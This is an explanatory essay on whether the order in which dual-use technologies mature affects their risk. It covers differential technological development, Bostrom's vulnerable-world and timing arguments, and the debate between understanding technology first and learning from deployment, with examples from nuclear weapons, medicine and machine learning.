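# Whether the order in which dual-use technologies mature affects their risk

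## What the order of development means

A dual-use technology is one that people can use for both beneficial and seriously harmful purposes. Nuclear fission generates electricity and has destroyed cities, and software that steadies a hobbyist's drone will also steady one that carries explosives. Arguments about such technologies usually concern how fast they should advance and who should have them. A less familiar question is whether the order of development matters. People may learn to build and use a technology before or after they understand how it works and what it does, and ways to protect against its harms may arrive early or late. If the order affects the danger, governments, funders and laboratories can try to influence it as well as the speed of development.

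The term "dual-use" has a narrow and a broad meaning. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026) traces the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which used it in the 1990s for technologies that underlay weapons of mass destruction but also had peaceful purposes. The narrow meaning, now common in arms control and export control, covers anything with both civilian and military uses. The broad meaning covers any technology with a good primary purpose and a potentially harmful secondary one, whether or not the military is involved. It is more useful here because, as Righetti and Boulanin point out, military use and harmful use are not the same thing.

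### Four things that can mature at different times

To call a technology "mature" runs together several achievements that need not arrive together:

- Capability is what people can reliably make a technology do, whether or not they can explain it.
- Knowledge of mechanism is knowing why the technology works, well enough to predict its behaviour in untried conditions.
- Knowledge of effects is knowing what the technology does to people, society and the environment when it is in use.
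- A countermeasure is a means of preventing, containing or repairing the harm the technology can do.

Early engineers could build a car that ran, and they understood quite well why the engine turned the wheels. But they knew much less about what a collision does to a human body, or what exhaust does to the air of a crowded city. Seat belts, crumple zones and airbags came decades after the first cars. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, cites car safety as a case where the technology spread slowly enough for people to observe the harm and design protection against it.

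A countermeasure may also protect nobody if people don't adopt it or use it properly. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks meant to prevent unauthorised use. Sandberg notes that military resentment delayed their adoption for many years, and that officers may have set the codes to all zeros.

Within one technology, order refers to whether people understand its mechanism and effects before they use it. Under a policy of understanding first, they gain that knowledge before building or deploying a powerful capability, while under capability first they build it and learn from working with it. Between technologies, order refers to which one arrives first, typically a weapon or the defence against it. Sandberg illustrates this with an imagined history in which vaccines came before long sea voyages. Nothing strictly required them to come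 after, and he argues that the earlier vaccines would have prevented the massive pandemics in the New World.

That example assumes that the vaccine's owners would have shared it. Nielsen (2024) observes in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* that a vaccine can become a weapon when its owners deny it to another group, and mentions reports of invaders who deliberately spread smallpox while relying on their own immunity. Whether an order of development is good therefore depends on who controls the protective technology as well as when it is developed.

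Some technologies have to come after others because they depend on them. A telescope needs clear glass, and a computer needs some kind of switch, though relays, vacuum tubes and transistors all work. In other cases the order is more flexible. Sandberg gives the example of semaphore, which was known but went unused for a long time until somebody invested in it. Whichever technology comes first can then attract the money and set the standards and rules for those that follow.

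### Order, pace and delay

Slowing all research equally does not change the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose a dangerous technology is ten years away and the defence against it is fifteen years away. If all research runs at half speed, they arrive in twenty and thirty years. The dangerous technology still comes first, and the period without a defence grows from five years to ten.

Overall speed can shift the balance between attack and defence in another way. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) models large organisations at the frontier of science defending against small organisations that lag some years behind. If science grows at a rate *g* a year and the lag is *T* years, the ratio of defensive to offensive capability is proportional to (1 + *g*)^*T*. With a twenty-year lag, that factor is about 1.49 at 2% growth and 1.22 at 1%, so slower science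 shrinks the defenders' lead. This result depends on the assumption that the attackers are small and lag behind, so it offers no reassurance about attacks by a powerful state.

Gradual development is also different from development in a safer order. A technology that improves in many small steps gives people more warning and a clearer view of what is coming than one that arrives in a single jump, but a weapon can improve gradually for thirty years with no prospect of a defence. Delay by itself only makes a technology arrive later. It improves the order if somebody uses the extra years to develop the missing knowledge or protection, and it may also leave time for laws and norms that nobody had planned.

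The pace and order of development are connected in practice. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) gives two reasons for scaling up a technology slowly. One is that people learn whether it is harmful while its scale is still small. The other is that they gain time to mitigate the harm, which in the paper's model can become harder as the scale grows. In both cases, slowness is useful because something else develops in the meantime, either knowledge of the technology's effects or countermeasures.

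### Differential technological development

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper on existential risks, which are dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He doubted that bans would be enough, because somebody will probably develop any technology that promises large profits and needs neither rare materials nor large factories. With something like a self-replicating nanobot, a single violation could cause an existential catastrophe. He thought people could still influence how fast technologies advance and perhaps their order, so he proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. In biotechnology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons.

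Bostrom applied the idea to two technologies that did not yet exist: superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the human, and advanced nanotechnology, which might build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of its own machinery. He wanted superintelligence first. He argued that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that it would speed up work on nanotechnology so much that less time would pass between the arrival of dangerous replicators and adequate defences against them. Nanotechnology, if it came first, would do little about the dangers of superintelligence. He therefore based the ranking on which technology could help with the other, not on which was safer alone.

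Nielsen objects that superintelligence would make the nanotechnology problem worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. He also suspects that few people today would call work on superintelligence protective, and wonders whether opinion has simply followed the prevailing fear, which was nanotechnology in 2002 and is now AI. More broadly, he argues that "defensive" is hard to define. Many analysts of Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" programme, for example, argued that it would weaken deterrence by making an American first strike more tempting, even though a missile shield seems plainly defensive. The label is easy to apply to flame-retardant building materials but much harder to apply to the long-run effects of a new technology, which is where the idea was supposed to help.

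Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, whose work Convergence Analysis summarises, later widened the concept to "differential intellectual progress", which puts risk-reducing intellectual work of every kind ahead of risk-increasing work. For AI, they wanted progress on the scientific, philosophical and technological problems of safety to outpace progress on capability. This extended the concept from the order in which different technologies develop to the order of work within a single technology, since the work to advance first could now include understanding AI itself.

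Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) brought the idea into the academic literature on innovation policy with *Differential technology development*. Their model case was developing low-emission energy to curb climate change. They name three kinds of technology worth advancing early. As Sandberg describes them, safety technologies modify the risky technology, defensive technologies reduce its danger without modifying it, and substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk. The approach requires people to be able to anticipate a technology's impact and to alter the relative timing. Sandbrink and colleagues found both "sometimes viable", though critics of the approach dispute even that.

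Sandbrink and colleagues presented the idea more cautiously over time. The first version of *Differential technology development* (2022) called the approach a principle of responsible innovation. The December 2023 revision called it a "consideration", one among several and no substitute for broader governance. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024), dropped the old name. The underlying idea remains current in policy. The proposals listed in August by the newsletter Import AI (2026) include faster work on verifying AI systems, on resilience, and on defensive uses of AI.

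### Kinds of risk

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes five particularly important technical meanings of "risk", the first being an unwanted event that may or may not occur. Comparing two orders of development requires a quantity, so the probability of serious harm and its severity matter most.

Harm can come from accidents or from misuse, and knowledge affects the two differently. An engineer who knows why a reactor overheats can prevent an accident, but a finding about what makes a virus spread may help an attacker as much as a vaccine designer. The form of the knowledge also matters, and Righetti and Boulanin observe that a theoretical paper takes more effort to misuse than a mature software package. An order of development that reduces accidents may therefore not reduce misuse, or may even make it easier.

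A second distinction is between state risk, which accrues for as long as a situation lasts, and step risk, which comes from making a transition, however long the transition takes. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives an asteroid strike as an example of state risk, since one is more likely to have happened by 2030 than by 2029, and treats AI as perhaps the clearest case of step risk. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares the choice of when to develop superintelligence to heart surgery, where the untreated patient faces a small risk every day and the operation carries a much larger risk once.

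State risk and step risk can both be expressed through the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. State risk spreads the hazard over a long period, and step risk concentrates it around the transition. A hazard of 1% a year for ten years gives a total chance of about 10%, while half that rate for thirty years gives about 14%. A lower rate can therefore produce a higher total risk if it lasts longer, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds for some slow paths in AI.

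Judgements about order depend heavily on which risks are counted. In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence early, partly because of the risks from nanotechnology. According to the commentary *Superintelligence 27*, he considered fast progress in computer hardware broadly undesirable in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, largely because he judged the state risks of the world before AI to be low relative to the step risk from AI. In his 2026 paper he considers only the interests of people already alive, for whom ageing and disease are also a state risk, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

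Delaying one technology also gives other dangerous technologies time to arrive. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delaying AI by another year may well reduce total risk, but that delaying it by centuries probably would not. Eventually, each year of AI safety research would reduce risk by less than the possible arrival of another technology, such as self-replicating nanotechnology, would add that year.

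### Building, studying and deploying

"Before use" is ambiguous because development, study and deployment are separate stages. Researchers can study a technology in theory or through its precursors before building it. They can build it and study it under restrictions before deploying it. Or they can deploy it and learn from what happens. In the second case, understanding comes after the capability is built but before it is deployed, so people who seem to disagree about order may have different stages in mind.

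Bostrom's 2026 paper explicitly distinguishes the time until a system becomes technically deployable from any deliberate pause between that moment and deployment at scale. Safety researchers can study the system itself during the pause, whereas before it exists they can work only on precursors and theory. Bostrom assumes they would learn fastest in the first weeks or months of the pause. For many of his parameter settings, he recommends reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). If research on the finished system were no more productive than research on its precursors, that reason for building it quickly would disappear.

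The stages can also overlap. In a staged release, developers put out components or versions one at a time and watch for misuse in between. Righetti and Boulanin say OpenAI took this approach with its language models from GPT-2 to GPT-4. A technology can cause harm even before it is deployed, so the safety of building it before studying it depends on how well it is contained in the meantime. A modified pathogen can escape from the laboratory that made it, and a thief can copy software its owner never released.

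### What different kinds of evidence can show

An argument such as Bostrom's ranking of superintelligence and nanotechnology can establish that a certain order would be safer if its premises hold, but not how much safer, and people usually dispute the premises. Formal models improve on this by showing which quantities decide the answer and where a small change reverses it. Their outputs still depend on assumed inputs, and Bostrom, introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

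Experiments come closest to testing order directly, because a researcher can give one group an explanation before practice and another group practice before the explanation, then compare the results. But they are limited in scale, since it would be unethical to run a trial in which one group risks a catastrophe. Observing systems in use provides evidence about failures under real conditions, but it covers only what people have deployed and what somebody has noticed. A record without disasters is also weak evidence about rare ones.

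Historical cases offer a scale that experiments lack. They can show that a technology spread before anyone could explain it, who was hurt, and whether later knowledge helped to stop the harm. The main obstacle is that each case happened only once. Nobody can observe a sixteenth century in which vaccines preceded the ocean voyages, so any claim about what a different order would have done relies on judgement. Comparing several technologies helps somewhat, but they also differ in cost, secrecy, wartime pressure and destructive power, and any of these might explain a difference in harm that seems to come from the order of development.

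## The argument for understanding a technology before building it

The case for understanding a technology before building it depends on five claims, and many of its critics accept most of them. Written as premises, they are:

1. Ignorance of how a technology works hides failures that testing will miss.
2. Some failures are impossible to undo.
3. People can gain the missing knowledge without first building the dangerous capability.
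4. The knowledge adds more to safety than to danger.
5. Somebody is able to change the order of development.

When all five premises hold, people who build first take a risk that they could have reduced by waiting. The argument needs every premise, so modest doubts about each one compound. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should give all five only about a 33% chance. The premises can also hold for one technology and fail for another. For example, physicists can calculate a good deal about an explosion before causing one, but nobody can learn how a new drug affects patients without making the drug.

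### Failures that testing misses

A test shows how a technology behaved under the conditions tested. If a device passes 1,000 independent trials without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. That figure applies only to conditions resembling the trials. An engineer who understands the mechanism can work out which untested conditions would cause problems, and test those.

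The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2002) distinguishes two kinds of knowledge in *Useful Knowledge as an Evolving System*, a paper that draws on his book *The Gifts of Athena*. Propositional knowledge describes natural phenomena and their regularities, and prescriptive knowledge consists of instructions, much like recipes. Each technique rests on a body of propositional knowledge, which Mokyr calls its "epistemic base". The wider the base, the more people understand about how and why the technique works. When the base is extremely narrow, they know only that the technique works, which Mokyr sums up as "I tried it and it works, but I don't know how".

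The wider the base, the better people can improve a technique, extend its uses, make it cheaper and adapt it to new circumstances. Techniques on a narrow base tend to stagnate soon after they appear. Mokyr writes about economic growth, not safety, but the point also applies to debugging, because a repair is a kind of adaptation. When a technique fails and nobody can explain why it worked, the people repairing it can do little except try more things and see what works.

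In *Intellectual Debt*, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2019) applies a similar idea to machine learning. People take on intellectual debt when they accept answers that work without looking for the theory behind them. Medicine has long done this. Chemists made aspirin in 1897, and explaining how it works took most of the following century. The debt can be worth taking on, and Zittrain thinks it would be pedantic to refuse a life-saving drug because its mechanism is unknown.

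A technology that works without being understood can fail when conditions change. Students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that a person would see no difference, and Google's image classifier then identified it as guacamole with complete confidence. Researchers could not have predicted this error from the classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs. Technologies that no one fully understands can also interact. Ten drugs with unknown mechanisms form 45 pairs that might react badly together, and a hundred form 4,950, so doctors discover many interactions only after patients have taken the drugs. Zittrain proposes recording where people rely on unexplained answers, so that researchers can look for the missing theory where the stakes are highest.

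However, people have a long history of safely using things they could not explain, or explained wrongly. Mokyr himself points out that an epistemic base need not be true, and that people used techniques based on Ptolemy's astronomy with some success. He also suggests that users can trust a technique without a theory if they can easily see whether it works, but that if the results are hard to verify, or the technique may have unintended side effects, their confidence has to come from the underlying knowledge. The first premise is therefore more convincing for failures that are rare, delayed or concealed than for those that show up at once.

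### Failures that cannot be undone

A hidden failure may be tolerable if people can survive it and correct the design. Several de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed soon after the model entered service. Nielsen cites the Comet as a case where society learned well, because other manufacturers studied the crashes and quickly built much safer aircraft. He argues that this "safety loop" works when the danger falls immediately and visibly on customers, but works poorly when the harm is slow, diffuse or hard to measure, or falls on third parties. The loop cannot work if the first failure leaves nobody able to try again.

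Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back because they can't un-invent a technology. Some black balls would cause harm through malice or bad incentives, such as a weapon of mass destruction that anyone could make at home. The kind most relevant to understanding a technology before building it is the "type-0" vulnerability, a technology with a hidden risk whose discovery leads by default to accidental devastation. He defines devastation as at least the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade.

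He illustrates this with two nuclear calculations. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, realised that the heat of a nuclear explosion might start a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the surrounding air or water. Robert Oppenheimer ordered further calculations, which indicated that it would not, and the first nuclear test confirmed this in 1945. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the actual yield was 15. They had assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the fuel would contribute, but the other contributed more energy. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. If the physicists had made an equally easy mistake about the atmosphere, and the atmosphere had been able to ignite, the 1945 test would have ended life on Earth.

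Bostrom also considers a case in which the calculations had left a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere, and settling the matter would have taken ten more years. The project's leaders would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. He doesn't count this as a clear type-0 case, because the disaster would have come partly from a failure to coordinate. In a true type-0 case, the people in charge would proceed even if they were perfectly coordinated, because they wrongly believed the benefits outweighed the harms. Understanding the technology first should help most there, since a correct belief would be enough to stop them, whereas people in a race may know about the danger and build anyway.

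No invention has yet proved to be a type-0 ball. Bostrom accepts that no civilisation appears to have destroyed itself with its own inventions, though he attributes this to luck rather than careful policy. He considers the risk of accidental devastation negligible for most inventions, but says it could be significant for those that disturb nature in some new way or create conditions without historical precedent. The second premise therefore gives little reason to hold back an ordinary machine or material.

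Waiting can also do permanent harm, because people die before life-saving technologies arrive. The US think tank IFP cites the grantmaker Jacob Trefethen's list of achievable medical technologies, including malaria vaccines and tuberculosis vaccines for adults, which together would save around 3.6 million lives a year. A catastrophe that killed 15% of the world's population would kill more than 1.2 billion people, so a 1% chance of one equals, in expected deaths, about three and a half years' delay to everything on Trefethen's list. If deaths were all that mattered, a delay that removed the whole 1% risk would be worthwhile only if it were shorter than that.

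### Knowledge gained in advance

The atmospheric calculation is good evidence that people can sometimes learn about a danger before creating it. Before anyone had exploded a nuclear bomb, Teller and his colleagues calculated that one was unlikely to set the air on fire. Physicists have since done the same for particle accelerators. They analysed whether a collision might produce a stable black hole, or "strange matter" that converts ordinary matter into more of itself, and found a negligible chance of either.

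In both cases a well-developed theory already covered the question. Where no such theory exists, the main rebuttal is that people gain much of the knowledge only by working with the technology. Expertise in older technology may be a poor substitute. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who was the US armed forces' chief of staff in 1945, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off and said that he spoke as an expert in explosives. Leahy was an expert, and had taught physics and chemistry at the naval academy, but nothing about chemical explosives suggests that two inert lumps of metal, each light enough for one person to carry, could destroy a city when brought together.

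Theory can also be wrong, as it was for Castle Bravo, and nobody may notice the error until the technology exists. Bostrom raises this worry about the accelerator studies, because he thinks their analysis is far more likely to contain a hidden flaw than a disaster is to happen if the analysis is right. Suppose physicists calculate a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, but one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious error, and in those cases the real chance is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible error. Independent checks of the reasoning would do more to reduce this risk than a more precise calculation, which would do little.

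Nielsen describes a further limit for superintelligence. If people today can describe a route to catastrophe in detail, then finding that route does not require superhuman intelligence. Advance study will therefore tend to miss the dangers that only a superintelligence would find. A policy of understanding first also needs a stopping point, but Mokyr notes that an epistemic base has no upper limit, because people can always learn more about the processes involved. Somebody has to decide how much understanding is enough, and a critic can reasonably ask for that standard before agreeing to wait.

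### Knowledge that serves safety and danger

Over the long run, knowledge seems to have made life much safer. IFP points out that until recently half of all children died before adulthood, and credits the scientific and industrial revolutions with germ theory, vaccines and antibiotics. Nielsen observes that violence between people has declined over the past four centuries, even as science and technology greatly increased what one person can do. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a related argument for interpretability research, which he sees as a way to find faults inside AI models.

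Nielsen nevertheless thinks the deepest problem is that understanding the world better allows people to build more powerful technologies, for good and for ill. The bomb that Leahy dismissed became plausible only to people who knew about relativity, particle physics and the exponential growth of chain reactions. Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", meaning simple, cheap instructions that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to cause a global catastrophe. Nobody knows of one today, but he thinks the limits of our present understanding may be all that keeps us from finding one.

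Mokyr's economic history supports the objection, perhaps more than he intended. In *Why Was the Industrial Revolution a European Phenomenon?*, Mokyr (2002) describes how shipbuilding, textile machinery, firearms and pumps all improved in bursts before 1750 and then levelled off. After about 1820 improvement no longer levelled off, because the knowledge underlying techniques (their "epistemic bases") was widening and each advance in technique could add to that knowledge. A wide base makes a technique easy to debug, but it also lets people keep making the technique more powerful. Someone who refuses to build until the science is ready may therefore end up with a technology that is better understood but much more powerful than the crude version would have been.

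Even knowledge of a danger can be dangerous. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery, and the physicist Leo Szilard discovers this in 1933. Szilard would want other physicists to stop publishing on the subject, but few would listen unless he explained why, and explaining would spread the secret. In the real world, attackers have sometimes used knowledge of nerve agents and pathogens.

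The fourth premise is easier to defend for specific knowledge of failures and effects than for broad knowledge of how a technology works. Knowing that a certain valve jams in the cold is of little use to an attacker, whereas a general theory of why matter releases energy helps everybody, including people designing weapons. This is a difficulty for the argument, because broad knowledge is what people most need to foresee failures nobody has yet met.

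### Changing the order

A sound argument for delaying a technology achieves nothing if nobody can delay it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed the "technological completion conjecture", that unless research and development effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. *Differential technological development*, a short guide on the EA Forum, quotes the conjecture alongside a common objection to restricting research, that if one country cuts funding for a dangerous field, somebody elsewhere will do the work.

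Bostrom rejects that conclusion. The conjecture is about whether people will obtain a capability, not when they will do so, who will get there first or what else will exist by then. He also notes that researchers who call funding cuts futile almost never say the same about funding increases. National self-interest might justify the double standard. A technology might bring its sponsor a small benefit but impose a larger harm on the whole world. A government that expects its rivals to build the technology anyway will suffer the harm either way, so it may as well collect the benefit. It could therefore build first even if it accepted every other premise of the argument.

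IFP cites three U.S. precedents for deliberately changing how a technology develops. President Roosevelt classified all fission research in 1942, which prepared the way for later nonproliferation policy. The Human Genome Project created public tools and data for gene sequencing. Operation Warp Speed helped deliver a Covid vaccine in nine months, more than ten times the normal speed. Nuclear weapons have also spread more slowly than most experts expected. These cases show that governments can restrict a technology or speed one up. They are weaker evidence for understanding a technology before building it, because no government in these cases held back a powerful capability until scientists could explain it.

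Some societies have refused a technology. Tokugawa Japan banned firearms, and Mokyr says that religious rules kept the printing press out of the Islamic world for centuries. But he argues that once industrialisation had begun in Europe, no other society was safe from its effects, however stable it had been. A country that delays a technology while others adopt it may therefore be unable to preserve its existing social order.

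Choosing an order also requires some idea of what research will find, and Mokyr thinks the growth of knowledge is very hard to predict. In the late eighteenth century many scientists, including Coulomb, believed that electricity and magnetism were unrelated. In 1819 Hans Oersted brought a compass needle near a wire carrying a current, and the needle turned. Mokyr thinks much of what followed was almost inevitable, but nobody could have planned when the observation that started it would happen.

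Nielsen is more hopeful about imperfect bans than Bostrom was in 2002. He compares them to the locks on his house, which are worth having even though they would not stop a determined burglar. He suggests that public opposition has prevented or greatly delayed some kinds of nuclear technology, without any direct ban, by making them expensive to develop. How profitable a technology looks depends partly on how people receive it. Monopolies can also help delay a technology. The Dutch company ASML dominates the most advanced chip-printing equipment, and the United States has used that position since 2018 to restrict sales to China. Nielsen thinks rivals could eventually copy the machines, but perhaps not for well over a decade, which would allow time for a good deal of research.

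Nielsen questions whether anyone knows which technologies to delay. This is the classification problem he raised when objecting to the label "defensive". Informed people who find the answer obvious give opposite answers. For example, a second-strike force is a nuclear arsenal able to survive an attack and retaliate. It can devastate a country, yet its purpose is to deter anyone from striking first. Nielsen argues that whether it protects depends on the owner's institutions and military doctrine, and on how easily the owner could use it for a first strike.

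The details of the hardware also matter. Bostrom reports the common view among nuclear strategists that missile-carrying submarines made the Cold War more stable, because neither side could expect to destroy the other's fleet in a first attack. Hardened missile silos could also survive an attack, but the number needed to guarantee retaliation might be enough to disarm the other side, which would make a crisis more dangerous. The missile shield planned under Reagan raised the same problem with a defensive system.

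Nielsen gives geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, as another disputed case. Some see it as protection against global warming, but Bostrom advises against developing forms of it that would let individuals drastically change the climate on their own. The climate scientist Alan Robock has warned that it might disrupt the Indian monsoon and with it the food supply of a large population. People need to know a technology's effects to settle such disputes, but they often lack that knowledge when they must choose what to develop first. The problem also arises within a single technology. Nielsen and others argue, for example, that some AI safety work has plausibly hastened superintelligence.

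### The argument applied to AI

The best-known versions of the argument come from people associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wanted safety work to outpace capability work so that people would build a safe superhuman AI before they were able to build just any superhuman AI. Their reason was the starkest form of the second premise, that humanity may not get another chance if the first such system is unsafe. They asked only for a change in relative speed, which is compatible with the completion conjecture.

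In 2014 Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein of the same institute wrote a research agenda that Nielsen quotes. They argued that builders who are confident in an AI system because it seems to behave well also need "a solid theoretical understanding of why that confidence is justified". They believed researchers could already begin the foundational work.

By the time Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), AI capability had moved far ahead of understanding. They describe modern AI systems as grown rather than crafted. Engineers understand the procedure that adjusts a model's billions of numbers, but not how those numbers produce its behaviour. They argue that tests on an AI too weak to overpower humanity cannot settle whether a safety method is adequate, because the method must then work on the first attempt on an AI that is strong enough. They compare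 this to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot bring back for repairs.

Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, so they rely far more on the fifth premise than Muehlhauser and Salamon did. Nielsen's defence of imperfect bans only partly supports their proposal because a single breach could be fatal, as with Bostrom's self-replicating nanobots. An imperfect ban would therefore be useful only for what researchers learned before somebody broke it.

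## The argument for building first and learning from use

Yudkowsky and Soares treat the gap between what AI systems can do and what people understand about them as a reason to stop, while many engineers see it as normal for a new technology. The two views clashed in December 2017 at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, where Ali Rahimi of Google said in an award speech that machine learning had become "alchemy". Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reports that he credited alchemists with metallurgy, glass-making and some medicines, though they also believed they could turn base metals into gold. He thought machine learning had the same mixture of working methods and missing explanations, which worried him because people were starting to use it in healthcare and public debate. According to *Google AI Expert*, a Live Science article, he contrasted such uses with photo-sharing services,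 where less was at stake.

Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, replied the next day. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he called the comparison insulting and wrong, and argued that artifacts have almost always preceded the theory that explains them. He gave five examples:

- The lens and the telescope came before the theory of optics.
- The steam engine came before thermodynamics.
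- The aeroplane came before the aerodynamics of flight.
- Radio and data communication came before information theory.
- The computer came before computer science.

LeCun also suggested that the pattern arises because theorists choose to study simple phenomena unless a complicated one has practical importance. If he is right, a policy of understanding a technology before building it may mean waiting for knowledge that nobody has much reason to produce.

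A common objection is that earlier engineers could rely on better-understood natural science. James Clerk Maxwell worked out the theory of electromagnetic waves in the 1860s, some twenty years before Heinrich Hertz produced them in a laboratory, although radio did precede information theory, which Claude Shannon published in 1948. Alan Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936, before anybody had built an electronic one, and the steam engine drew partly on earlier work on air pressure. For each artifact LeCun chose a theory that came later, but a critic can often choose one that came earlier. Deep learning also rests on well-understood calculus and electronics, so the contrast is one of degree. Still, radio engineers could use Maxwell's equations to predict a great deal about how their waves would behave, whereas knowing how training adjusts a network's numbers helps much less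 in predicting what the finished network will do.

LeCun's history is a claim about how knowledge grows, and it could be correct without showing that building first is safe. He called Rahimi's attitude "dangerous", but he meant dangerous to research. He wrote that the same attitude had led the field to abandon neural networks for over ten years, although they worked well in practice. His list doesn't include how many people early aircraft killed. Even if theory usually comes later, building first is safe only if the failures in between are tolerable, which is easier to believe of telescopes than of aircraft.

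The two men disagreed less than their first exchange suggested. In his *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods were important and sped up progress. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that would let newcomers share the insights of experts. LeCun liked the idea but suspected that simple theorems about neural networks would not always exist, just as physicists have no general formula for the motion of three bodies under gravity.

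LeCun compared working only with methods that theory covers to looking for lost car keys under a street light. In Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak thought this was fair if the aim is to get something working, but argued that it makes sense to start where the light is best and work outwards when trying to understand the terrain. Barak, who teaches cryptography, also compared that field's early days to alchemy. That comparison is less favourable to building first, because a cipher can appear to work perfectly while an enemy is reading every message.

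### Studying the real object

Rahimi's proposed remedies include removing parts of an algorithm one at a time to see whether it still works, and running sanity tests on its results. Both require a working algorithm. The simplest argument for building first is that much research on complicated technologies also requires a working version to study.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a tool that the health-records company Epic developed to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors an overwhelming number of false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so some of its apparent accuracy came from cases that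 doctors had already spotted. Use in hospitals exposed a weakness that the company's tests had missed, but someone who had thought carefully about the inputs could have found the error without putting any patient at risk.

The need to study a real system justifies building one, but not necessarily releasing it. Bostrom (2026) accepts the argument in this limited form, proposing to build quickly and then pause before deployment. But testing during a pause can't reproduce the variety of ordinary use. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot began to behave bizarrely in long conversations, and Narayanan and Kapoor infer that its developers hadn't expected people to talk to it for more than a few turns. Testers could easily have held long conversations with it, but someone would have had to think of trying that.

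### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they can't yet foresee its harms. By the time the harms are obvious, the technology is so embedded in the economy and daily life that changing it is slow and expensive.

Supporters of building first emphasise that foresight is difficult. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 463*, relays the legal scholar Matthew Tokson's point that people have a very poor record of predicting how technologies will develop. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude, in a later guide to their essay on the website AI as Normal Technology, that policymakers will have to react nimbly to effects nobody could foresee, and they warn against "the false comfort of prediction".

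However, the other half of the dilemma counts against building first. By the time society sees the harm, it may be unable to do much about it. Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay uses social media as an example. People can usually trace the cause of a car crash and blame the maker, but researchers still dispute what harm social media does, and regulators have acted slowly while companies pressed ahead with similar designs.

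People sometimes foresee a harm and still fail to prevent it. Alexander Fleming warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that careless use of penicillin would breed resistant bacteria. Doctors overprescribed antibiotics anyway, and AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* lists the result among the crises that people wish they had tackled decades earlier. In such a case, acting on what people already knew would have helped more than learning more about the effects.

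Collingridge himself concluded that people should keep their decisions easy to correct and prefer technologies that remain flexible after their introduction. This favours building first only when the builder can reverse course. For example, a company can withdraw a chatbot from its website, but it cannot recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights (the numbers that make it work).

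### Learning from small failures

Many safety measures began as responses to failures that society could absorb. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced limits such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Kapoor and Narayanan, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) describes a similar pattern in computer security. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and fifteen-year-olds could bring down major websites. Developers responded with automated testing, better updates and payments to people who reported flaws, and nobody had to restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that attackers had the advantage for a time, and that government help might have reduced the damage.

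Wide use reveals rare faults much faster than a trial does. If a fault appears once in 10,000 uses, a trial of 100 uses has about a 1% chance of finding it, while a million uses will produce about a hundred cases. This is an excellent way to learn when the harm is minor, such as a badly translated menu. But if each case is a death, about a hundred people will die, and a test designed by somebody who understood the mechanism might have found the fault without any deaths.

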